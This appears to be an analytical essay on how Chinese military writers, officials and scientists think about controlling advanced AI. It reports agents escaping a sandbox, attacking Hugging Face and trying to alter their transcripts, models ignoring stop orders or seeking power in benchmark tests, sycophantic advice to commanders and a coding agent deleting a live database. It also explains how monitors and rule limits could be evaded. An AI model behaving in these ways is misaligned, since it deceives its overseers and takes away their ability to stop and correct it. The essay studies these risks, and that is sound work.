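They mention only two arrangements, people "in the loop" with full oversight and people "out of the loop" altogether. According to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, PLA Daily has elsewhere described a middle course, a human "on the loop", in which the machine acts within set limits and the commander can step in. That works if the commander has time to notice a mistake and stop it, which he may not have against an enemy whose main advantage is speed.

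### A machine cleverer than its commanders

So far the dilemma concerns a machine that does what its makers intended. Rong and Hu also consider the possibility that AGI will surpass people. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. They add that some research teams doubt people could supervise a superintelligent AI.

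Hinton's remark undermines both answers to the question of who should decide to fire, although Rong and Hu don't say so. Leaving the decision to people protects them only if the AGI can't get around whoever makes it, for example by presenting the battlefield so that only one order seems sensible. Letting the AGI decide is tolerable only if people can take back control. A machine much cleverer than its commanders might get around them or prevent them from taking back control.

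Hinton's remark covers only the cases he knows of, and he has elsewhere allowed one exception, the baby that controls its mother. Armies could add others, since generals routinely command scientists who are cleverer than they are. But those scientists need a salary, can be arrested, and think at about the same speed as the general. An AGI might have none of these limits, so the army's long experience of controlling clever people gives little reason to think it could control an AGI.

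Rong and Hu return to control later in the essay, when they discuss the nature of war. They write that AI must stay under human control because people may misuse it in moments of passion or impulse. They add that it needs oversight because people train it and it will never be free of bias, and that it must be "aligned" to human values. These are reasons to control a powerful tool, but they don't explain how anyone could control a machine more capable than the people who trained it. Aligning such a machine with human values would be a way to do so, but Rong and Hu don't explain how to achieve that.

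They leave open who should hold firing authority, and whether and how people could supervise a superior machine. The essay ends with their short-term concerns, urging readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, strengthen oversight and guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI. In his afterword, Ye Chaoyang rules out the most obvious precaution, not building AGI, because he says nobody can halt technological development. An army that accepts this, and fears the enemy's AGI at least as much as its own, will probably build AGI without answering these questions about control.

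### What Chinese defence experts worry about

Other Chinese writers on military AI mostly discuss systems that exist or soon could. Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and future war, published from 2020 to 2022, for the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities without PLA ties wrote 12. The remaining 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

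Many of the articles include doubts that also appear in American debates. The experts call current AI "weak", or narrow, and say it can't make value judgements or tell fighters from civilians. They worry that commanders won't trust advice that no one can explain. Several also think the PLA is behind the US military.

They use "control" for quite different problems, which are easier to see side by side.

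| How people lose control | Worries in the articles |
|---|---|
| The system fails | Too little combat data, skewed training, behaviour that nobody can predict or explain |
| An enemy interferes | Poisoned training data, altered algorithms, hackers who take over a system |
| AI escapes human direction | Humans may be unable to control AI completely, which could endanger society |

The last row comes closest to Rong and Hu, but Bresnick gives only two examples of worries about controllability, compared with eight about explainability. He chose them as illustrations, so the counts don't show how common each worry was. The other controllability example is a call for restrictions on military AI, which could refer to any of the three problems.

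The remedies also mostly address the first two rows. The authors recommend partnerships with commercial data companies and networks that keep working after a break-in. Some want to use blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to protect data from tampering. Better records would also help. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data was still on paper and seldom digitised.

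Most of the experts Bresnick cites think that new technology could make war between great powers more likely, by encouraging pre-emptive strikes or speeding up a crisis. Some fear cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and others fear that a biased algorithm would raise a false alarm and lead to a misjudgement. They still favour developing the weapons, which they see as the PLA's best chance of winning. Ding and Jiang (2025), two civilian scholars in Shanghai, reach a similar conclusion in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (The Impact of American AI Armament on China–US Strategic Stability). They argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely, and recommend that China improve its own intelligentized forces while promoting global rules.

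Bresnick's sample is dated because it ends just as ChatGPT appeared. He also warns that authors may censor themselves and may not know about secret programmes. Because open criticism could damage a career, he treats their recommendations as hints about the PLA's weaknesses. This is sensible for recommendations about data or sensors, but an author who calls for controllable AI may only be repeating official language.

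A more recent paper suggests the worries haven't changed much. According to Colville in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, researchers in the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department published it in August 2025. They described a "trust crisis" caused by opaque algorithms and noted that an enemy can use AI to find the security gaps that one's own AI is watching. They also asked whether the operator, the developer or the state should answer for a war crime committed with AI. Colville thinks a paper from such a source might be deliberate signalling. Even so, its warnings are about AI that people use and who takes the blame for it.

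### AI that agrees with the commander

According to Liu, PLA Daily warned in June 2026 that AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, even endorsing obvious errors. Keeping a human in charge would not remove this danger. The newspaper attributed the tendency to training with human feedback. People who rate a chatbot's answers often prefer those that agree with them, so training rewards agreement.

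According to the article, such a model could trap officers in "information cocoons" when used in command. The model might distort its assessment to support a plan the commander had already chosen, and leave out the alternatives. The article named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, and warned of avoidable losses and collateral damage.

Flattery from an AI can make human control meaningless, even when a person still makes the decision. For example, a commander might think his plan has a 60 percent chance of being sound. An honest system approves 80 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of bad ones, so its approval should raise his confidence to 86 percent. A flattering system approves 95 percent of his sound plans and 85 percent of his bad ones, so its approval should raise his confidence only to 63 percent. If he mistakes the flattering system for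 an honest one, he will be 86 percent confident instead.

Other militaries also have to deal with sycophantic AI. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) describes research by Jonathan Kwik, who proposed better design and better training for military users. But an army where contradicting a superior is risky may find sycophancy harder to notice, because human subordinates already behave this way.

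Qi (2026), a civilian at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that AI is now "embedded" at many points in military systems. He thinks that a very fast battlefield could move too quickly for commanders or "seduce" them into escalating, and that leaving the final decision to a human therefore isn't enough. By the time a general decides, software may have selected the reports he reads, ranked the targets and estimated the enemy's intentions.

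### What the Defence Ministry means by human control

The Defence Ministry gave the clearest recent official position in a statement on military AI on 11 March 2026. A reporter had asked its spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, about reports that Washington was demanding unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and about its use in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that letting AI influence war decisions too much, and giving algorithms power over life and death, would erode ethics and accountability. He said it could also lead to technology running out of control, and might make the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* a reality.

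His remedy was that people must take the lead in military uses of AI. The Chinese phrase is 由人主导, "led by people", which the ministry's English version translates as "human primacy". The English version also has a sentence, absent from the Chinese, saying that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, but it doesn't define "relevant". Foreign reports such as TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* carried this stronger version. The Chinese commitment is looser, since a person can lead a process without controlling each weapon in it.

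Jiang's answer deals well enough with how much a government should let software decide. His complaint about "excessive" influence implies that some influence is acceptable, and a government can set the limit by order. But the machines in *The Terminator* act without permission, and telling officers to stay in charge does nothing about a system that can deceive or disobey them. Jiang treated runaway technology as a consequence of reckless delegation, which implies that careful delegation would prevent it. That may be true of today's weapons, but for a superior machine it assumes that people can keep control, which Rong and Hu were unsure about.

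The history of the official line also suggests that it is mainly about delegating decisions to machines. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, show that Chinese position papers called for human control of AI in 2021 and 2022. In a working paper of July 2022, China said that acceptable autonomous weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". Diplomats were then arguing about drones and missiles that choose their own targets. Su and Yuan also quote Chinese analysts who list more autonomous launchers among the ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons, so the writers in this field didn't think human control ruled out much automation.

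China's civilian internet regulator has been more explicit than its Defence Ministry about AI escaping control. In its 2024 safety framework, the regulator said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The government could apply this description to weapons, but Jiang instead used a film to criticise the United States.

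### Why the party wants people in command

PLA Daily often repeats the principle of human command. Lim searched the newspaper's archive by keyword and found 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025 that explicitly gave commanders the final decision over AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share making this point grew from about 5 percent to about 6 percent.

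The usual reason given for leaving decisions to humans is that only a human commander can bear the responsibility and risk of war. This argument doesn't depend on how good the machine is, since even an AI that won every wargame couldn't stand trial for a massacre. But it only addresses who should decide, and can't show that people would manage to keep that power.

The Communist Party has its own reason to want AI kept under control. A machine that decided for itself when to go to war would violate the principle that the party commands the gun, just as a mutinous general would. The college that built a virtual commander confined it to the laboratory. Yet leaders might also see AI as more obedient than a general. Lim points out that after a series of purges, only Xi Jinping and one other member remained on the Central Military Commission by August 2026, and that the other man had never commanded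 troops in the field. Lim cites three American analysts, including Bresnick, who suggest that China's leaders may want AI to make up for officers they don't trust.

Articles in PLA Daily offer almost no support for that idea. They defend the *commander's* authority, and they use the language of battle more than 20 times as often as the language of party control. "Human control" could also describe an AI that answered directly to Xi and bypassed the officer corps. Officers have a professional interest in opposing that arrangement, which may partly explain why they insist on commanders in particular. Lim cautions that arguments in operational language can still serve political purposes. Either way, the officers' insistence on commanders is weak evidence of whether they think a superior machine would obey.

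The purges may also make the PLA's AI less reliable. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready even when it isn't, and decision-support systems trained on those reports will reproduce the exaggeration. Systems that rely on cameras and sonar are less vulnerable. Lim found well over a hundred PLA Daily articles that discuss AI together with data integrity, but none that connects bad data to political pressure on officers. He couldn't tell whether the writers had missed the connection or just couldn't print it. For the same reason, the newspaper's lack of articles about superhuman AI doesn't prove that officers haven't thought about it.

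### After the American agents broke out

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had been working on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. None alerted a human. METR found that at least a fifth showed an interest in altering their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

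Neither half of the PLA debate fully covers the incident. Nobody had delegated the decision to attack Hugging Face, so a rule about who may authorise an attack would not have helped. The agents also didn't need to be more intelligent than people, because they were persistent, numerous and able to find holes in software. Rong and Hu tied the loss of control to AGI surpassing humanity, but an army could lose control of a cyber agent much earlier. An officer who ordered one into an enemy's network might find that it had also broken into the network of a neutral country, which would blame him.

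The public reaction in China came mostly from civilians and state media:

- People's Daily Online's *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), in Japanese, also brought up *The Terminator*, and its headline credited a Chinese-made AI with helping to clean up.
- Beijing Review's *Who's watching the machines?* (2026) called the incident a fault line in AI security governance, and worried about agents that take unauthorised actions.
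- Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, said that no human had told the agents to attack, and that researchers must learn how to stop groups of agents from amplifying risks together.

None of these accounts quotes a PLA officer on the incident. But in 2025 PLA Daily published more than 200 articles a month that mentioned AI, so officers may well have commented elsewhere.

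The civilian security services did respond, but to a different danger. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the same risks.

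That became harder to maintain in October. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* describes a report by a research group, Swarmchasers, on AI agents that seemed to be running on Tencent's cloud service. Between 28 September and 8 October, the agents left their sandbox and tried 2,818 times to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. They were looking for ordinary facts, such as where the entrances to parks and zoos were, and most attempts failed. Tencent confirmed that other developers' models had browsed the web unexpectedly on its platform, and said that it had found no sign of deliberate or coordinated action.

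Military software could do the same thing with worse results. If a system like the battalion staff agent searched an outside service for missing facts without permission, its queries could reveal to the service's owner, or anyone watching the network, which beach the battalion was interested in.

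## How do Chinese scientists propose to control superintelligence?

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng asked whether people could supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves, and left the question open. A small group of Chinese computer scientists has tried to answer it. They propose to limit what such a machine can do, build it so that it cares about people, and test today's models for early signs of trouble. Engineers could already build some of this, but it would work much better on a powerful AI than on a superhuman one.

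### The dangers listed in 2021

Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University described the dangers of AGI and possible defences in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). Their co-authors included Huang Tiejun, the founder of BAAI, and the computer scientist Gao Wen. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a project on AI security and technological independence (自主可控).

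The Chinese title uses the older term 强人工智能 (strong AI), and the team thought of AGI as a machine with consciousness and values of its own. They expected it to obey people at first and gradually to make its own decisions. They named three sources of danger:

1. **Models that nobody can explain.** If a system diagnoses a patient and doctors can't tell which facts it used, they know only how often it has been right before.
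2. **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket once failed because a number was too large for its hardware to handle, and a faulty assumption in trading software helped to cause a crash on Wall Street.
3. **Uncontrollable autonomous consciousness (自主意识).** An AGI could design its own rules for improving itself, and become far more capable than the people who made it.

The first two dangers already exist in ordinary software. The third combines consciousness with self-improvement, although a program could rewrite its own code without being conscious. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 caused a loss of control, whether or not they were conscious.

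Liu and colleagues propose assessing an AGI by its capability, motive and behaviour. For capability, they look for the point at which computers can design intelligence without people. For motive, they borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist. They treat behaviour as a principal-agent problem, like that of an owner who can't watch a manager all day. An AGI could change its behaviour to suit the situation, so good behaviour in early tests would reveal little about how it would behave later.

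Statistics can't solve that problem. If an agent passes 1,000 out of 1,000 tests, testers can normally be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. But this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. An agent that recognises tests could pass a million of them and still fail in its first real use. Liu and colleagues give no scores or thresholds, so their assessment lists concerns without providing a way to measure them.

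### Which defences are concrete?

The most specific proposal separates an AGI's values from its actions. One network would learn values and use them to guide a second network that chooses what to do. Engineers would find it very hard to control the first network's reasoning, so they would add fixed rules to the second and check every action against them. A separate monitor would use "trusted computing", a security technology that checks whether software behaves as expected. The monitor would follow the sequence of actions and interrupt the AGI if its values seemed to have gone wrong.

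Neither the rules nor the monitor is enough alone. A rule against sending more than 10 megabytes out of a network at once would not stop an agent from sending a gigabyte as 100 files of 10 megabytes. A monitor that examines the whole sequence could catch this. But it would have to recognise a harmful sequence, and a machine that plans better than its makers might choose one that seems harmless until it is complete. The monitor also judges the AGI by its behaviour, which Liu and colleagues had said was an unreliable guide.

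Their other proposals vary a good deal in how much they specify.

| Proposal | How definite it is |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules for each action | Engineers could write and test them now |
| A monitor that can interrupt the AGI | A design, but no criterion for when to interrupt |
| Standard modules, training methods and datasets | Specific, but aimed largely at efficiency and repeatable results |
| Explaining deep learning mathematically | A research goal, with several possible approaches |
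| Choosing the AGI's motives in advance | A survey of Bostrom's options and their weaknesses |
| Giving AGI human values | A goal, with possible methods |
| International cooperation and training experts | General recommendations |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an AGI's motives is difficult. An AI told to make people smile, for example, could do so by stimulating their facial muscles. Developers could instead start with an agent whose motives are acceptable and make it more intelligent, but they warn that its motives might not survive the change. To give an AGI human values, they suggest reinforcement learning, or evolutionary algorithms that generate many sets of rules and keep the best. But evolution took millions of years to shape human values, so they think reproducing the process may require simulating a whole brain, which nobody can yet do.

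Some of Liu and colleagues' recommendations conflict. They conclude that an AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, yet they also want researchers to build AI that learns how to learn. They name uncontrollable consciousness as a main danger, but they want researchers to explore ways to give AI human-like consciousness. They expect an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to end in catastrophe. They propose designing a controlled one instead, but don't explain what would control it.

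### Zeng Yi's alignment in both directions

Zeng Yi, who wanted to replace language models with copies of the brain, has developed the most ambitious Chinese proposal for controlling superintelligence. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) begin by pointing out that training on human feedback fails once the model's answers are too advanced for people to judge.

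Western researchers have tried using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI. In one experiment, a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised the training of the far more capable GPT-4, which kept much of its ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a strong model might learn to deceive its weak supervisor, and that a real superintelligence might not accept supervision.

They propose combining external oversight with motives built into the AI. The oversight resembles the 2021 design. Automated software would look for differences between the AI's values and people's and explain any it found, and people would make the final decisions. Safeguards would also have several levels, suited to AI at different stages of development.

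The inner part follows an account of how morality developed in mammals, in which a mother's care for her young gradually extended to mates, relatives and the wider group. The machine would acquire abilities in this order:

1. A sense of its own body, experience and abilities, and of the effects its actions have on others
2. The ability to tell itself apart from others and work out what they think and want
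3. Empathy, meaning that it responds to another's distress as if it were its own
4. Moral intuition, and eventually moral reasoning

Zeng's team compares this to bringing up a child and wants it to begin while AI is still weak enough to control. They cite experiments in which agents with simple forms of empathy put others' interests before their own. At BIGAI, Zhu Songchun also builds values into his agents, but they use those values to choose tasks, whereas Zeng wants a machine that would refuse to do harm.

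This is close to the option that Liu and colleagues had doubted, which was to start with a well-meaning agent and make it cleverer. Zeng and colleagues give no evidence that empathy would survive the increase in intelligence. They do recognise that an AI that understands what people think is better at both helping and deceiving them, so they also want outside oversight.

### Would people's values change too?

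Zeng and colleagues think people will have to change along with their machines. They expect a superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and want people and machines to work out shared values together. Their paper summarises an initial set of principles, including these:

| Who should follow them | Examples |
|---|---|
| People | Empathy, respect for AI's privacy, responsibility as creators, changes to the law |
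| AGI and superintelligence | Altruism, safety, not misunderstanding people, constraint mechanisms |
| Both | Mutual trust, respect for each other's rights and autonomy, collaboration |

Letting both sides change their values is risky because agreement no longer shows whose values prevailed. Suppose people rate the importance of privacy at 0 on a ten-point scale and a machine rates it at 10. If the machine closes a fifth of the gap in each round and people close a fiftieth, they eventually agree at about 0.9. If a persuasive machine closes only a fiftieth while people close nine fiftieths, they agree at 9. A test that measured only the disagreement would show perfect alignment in both cases.

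Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call this problem "reverse value alignment", in which values flow from AI to people. In their account, AI first deceives people about its values, then people hand over their authority, and finally AI "colonises" human values. They still recommend treating humans and AI as two balanced subjects. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and recognition, to alignment.

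Zeng and colleagues call for red lines that nobody may cross, such as human safety, and these are their best protection against a persuasive machine. The red lines would have to stay fixed while other values changed, but the paper doesn't explain who would decide which values are fixed and which can change.

A right to exist is a harder problem, because engineers need to be able to switch off a faulty AI, and one with a sense of self and a recognised right to exist would have a reason to object. Zeng and colleagues include "constraint mechanisms" among the machine's principles but don't explain which principle prevails when they conflict. They admit that nothing guarantees a superintelligence will live in harmony with people, and that failure by either side would ruin the arrangement.

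The philosopher Yang Qingfeng is more sympathetic to conventional approaches. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, writes that superalignment, the attempt to keep an AI much smarter than humans aligned with human intentions, has a solid logical basis. He reports that many consider Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI" too idealistic. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, proposes building AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it.

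### Testing models for signs of lost control

Zeng and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also helped build a set of tests covering 94 kinds of risk. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to 22 Chinese and American models.

One part covers catastrophic risks, such as models seeking power, copying themselves without permission and helping to make weapons of mass destruction. The researchers gave each model a scenario and asked what it would do, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the answer was dangerous. A separate test gave models long tasks with a strong incentive to finish and checked whether they obeyed an order to stop. The table shows the share of unsafe results for six of the models.

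| Model | Seeking power or escaping control | Ignoring an order to stop | Autonomous weapons and escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 100% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70% | 22% | 27% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 93% | 17% | 55% |

The results in the first two columns often differ. GPT-5.2 never gave a power-seeking answer but ignored every order to stop, while Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, did nearly the reverse. If both tests are sound, what a model says about power doesn't reliably predict whether people can interrupt it. The tests thus measure the 2021 worry about behaviour. The scores of 100 percent could also come from a flaw in the test, such as an instruction that some models consistently misread. Knowing what the models did after they received the order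 would help show whether this happened.

The other scores may also be unreliable. The power-seeking scores mostly move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests that the test had about 30 questions. With so few, a score of 50 percent could easily be 18 points too high or too low. GPT-4o is also an odd choice of judge, because it marked an average of 61 percent of its own answers on catastrophic risks as unsafe across the categories. A model can recognise a bad answer even if it would have given the same one, but human graders would make the results more convincing.

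Tong and colleagues conclude that safety tends to decline as models improve at reasoning, and that dangers such as power-seeking grow disproportionately as AI becomes more autonomous. Their average scores for catastrophic risk only partly support this.

| Earlier model | Unsafe answers | Later model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | GPT-5.2 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | Gemini 3 Flash | 28% |
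| Kimi K2 | 52% | Kimi K2.5 | 27% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 65% | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 68% |

Three of the four newer models were much safer than their predecessors on this measure. The team's main example of the trade-off is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning. It gave harmful answers to 45 percent of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary version. But it did better on catastrophic risks, with 37 percent unsafe answers compared with the ordinary version's 56 percent. Developers therefore seem able to improve both reasoning and safety, although tuning a model for one can damage parts of the other.

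Other Chinese laboratories run similar tests. Tong and colleagues cite a study by the Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, AI that conducts its own research without control, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The last three resemble what Liu and colleagues feared in 2021, but researchers can now try to measure them in models in everyday use.

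### Keeping the ability to stop a system

Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge professor who doubts that China is racing to AGI, jointly led the World Internet Conference's study *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). It recommends that developers of AI with potentially irreversible effects test for dangerous abilities before release and set limits in advance. It also recommends that developers make sure a person can take over, reduce what the system can do, return it to an earlier version, or shut it down.

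An incident they cite shows why a stop button alone isn't enough. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had asked it to pause changes. The platform responded by separating development databases from live ones. That kind of safeguard would work even if the agent ignored every order to stop, provided it couldn't find another way into the live database.

The study also found that few governments are ready. Of the 24 countries assessed, fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. The same was true of reporting incidents and near misses.

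Shutting down a model is much harder once its developer has released the weights, as many Chinese companies do. The developer can withdraw its own service, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model. That makes testing before release far more important.

Zhipu, the company Tang Jie founded, joined the AI safety organisation Concordia AI under its international name, Z.AI, to write guidelines for managing the risks of frontier open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has three contributors from Zhipu, whose mission is AGI and which publishes its models. Their involvement suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer takes catastrophic risk seriously enough to assign staff to it.

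Some political scholars have also begun to plan for the worst case. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, warns of an AI "Chernobyl". He wants designers to set safety thresholds, consider the worst outcome and add backup systems, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. The comparison is useful for hardware and procedures, but a superintelligent AI, unlike a reactor, might try to get around its safety systems.

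### The national safety framework

The government's main document on these risks is the 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It warns that AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. It sorts risks into those that come from the technology and those that come from its use, and matches them with technical and managerial measures.

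TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to the World Internet Conference study, the new version distinguishes risks within the technology, risks in its application and "derivative" risks, and includes measures specifically for managing AI agents. Two weeks later, agents on Tencent's cloud service left their sandbox and started querying a map company. The committee was evidently addressing the right problem, but the timing shows that guidance doesn't stop agents until companies build it into their systems.

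Laboratory practice seems to be some way behind these proposals. Observers for the Asia Society at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 found that Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of following government rules and gave little priority to loss of control. Contacts close to the regulators said that, to officials, "safety" mainly meant security and control of information. A framework can therefore discuss runaway AI while inspectors mostly check what chatbots say about politics. The observers noticed more interest in loss of control at some safety institutes.

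### Dialogues with Western scientists

Since October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security. The centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, writes that such talks cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and the meaning of shared terms. Her essay opens the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Both sides have published work on terminology, which is useful because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security".

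Xiao reports that many experts on both sides share the same concerns whatever their politics. As an organiser she is well placed to know, but people who join such talks are more likely to be worried than those who don't. Chinese and foreign researchers also influence each other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, cites Zeng's principles for symbiosis and his team's work on two-way alignment.

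In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Chinese scientists were among those who signed. Signing is good evidence that a scientist considers the danger serious, but it doesn't show how they would control a superintelligence. The best reason to sign may be a belief that nobody knows how to control one.

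The observers in Shanghai thought that Chinese officials were unlikely to give much support to proposals about loss of control, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI had better prospects. Several people they spoke to nevertheless suggested, unprompted, an international safety-testing standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a standard could include tests for loss of control even if governments adopted it mainly out of concern about bioweapons.

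### Scientists who think the danger is remote

Many scientists in China and elsewhere think this work is premature. Liu and colleagues collected several such views in 2021. Some scientists thought true AI was still very far off because existing methods were basically flawed, and others thought autonomous intelligence would need several decades and new mathematics. Liu and colleagues also wrote that Chinese universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the safety of AGI.

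In the World Internet Conference study, Zeng and his co-authors want precautions against an AI catastrophe because the consequences might be irreversible. The case for waiting is reasonable up to a point, since safety research on a machine that nobody can describe may turn out to be useless, and scientists have plenty of present harms to deal with. Zeng and his co-authors accept part of this argument. They think fraud, false information and failures in critical systems are the most pressing problems, and that people don't yet understand what conditions would trigger a catastrophe.

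But the 2021 forecasts predate ChatGPT, and AI has since improved faster than many experts expected. The methods that critics considered flawed now solve very hard mathematical problems. A scientist can still believe that superintelligence needs another breakthrough, but it is harder to argue that it is decades away.

Another objection is that a country that is cautious alone will fall behind. Liu and colleagues recorded the view that humanity would never be satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. Several Chinese developers made a more practical version of the argument, telling the Asia Society observers that American chip restrictions undermine safety because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners.

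Liang Wenfeng's figures show how large the difference could be. If DeepSeek has 20,000 advanced chips and an American competitor has 20 times as many, setting aside 1,000 chips for safety testing would take 5 percent of DeepSeek's computing power but only 0.25 percent of its competitor's. That is a real burden, but laboratories might not spend extra chips on safety even if they had them, since the same developers described the existing rules as a nuisance.

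### Do these scientists discuss military use?

These proposals discuss military AI only briefly, if at all. Liu and colleagues mention "new kinds of wars" among the problems AGI might bring, note that armed forces are adopting AI, and ask how to control AI weapons and avoid a harmful arms race. None of the defences they propose is designed for an army. Zeng and colleagues don't discuss armed forces in their work on two-way alignment. The World Internet Conference study calls military AI an important part of the subject but deliberately leaves it out.

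Tong and colleagues used questions about autonomous weapons to test whether AI models would escalate a conflict or remove people from decisions to kill. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 29 percent of the questions, and its Speciale version to 47 percent. The results are relevant to the PLA because some Chinese engineers have built a battlefield planning system on the related DeepSeek-V3. The scores don't show how that system would behave, since its designers may have changed the model's instructions or trained it further, but they are a good reason to test it in the same way.

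Zeng's proposal would create a more basic problem for an army, because a machine that feels empathy and can tell good from evil might refuse to attack or insist on judging for itself which targets are lawful. Zeng would presumably welcome this, but a commander would consider it disobedience. A designer could limit the machine's empathy to its own side, but that would remove most of what is supposed to make a superintelligence safe for everyone. The fixed rules and monitors proposed in 2021 would suit an army better because they don't depend on the machine's conscience, though they also depend less on human conscience.

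Scholars of international relations write more about war. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He suggests that China and the United States divide nuclear systems into separate steps, assess the risk at each one, and agree which steps AI must not touch. He also wants to extend the rule that people control nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, although governments would first have to decide which systems count as strategic.

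Xiao describes how a loss of control could start a conflict. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may not be able to tell whether another country's AI has malfunctioned or attacked on purpose. A channel for reporting AI incidents would help if the government receiving a report believed it. The country whose AI had escaped might also have to reveal what the system was for, which it would be especially reluctant to do if the system belonged to its armed forces.
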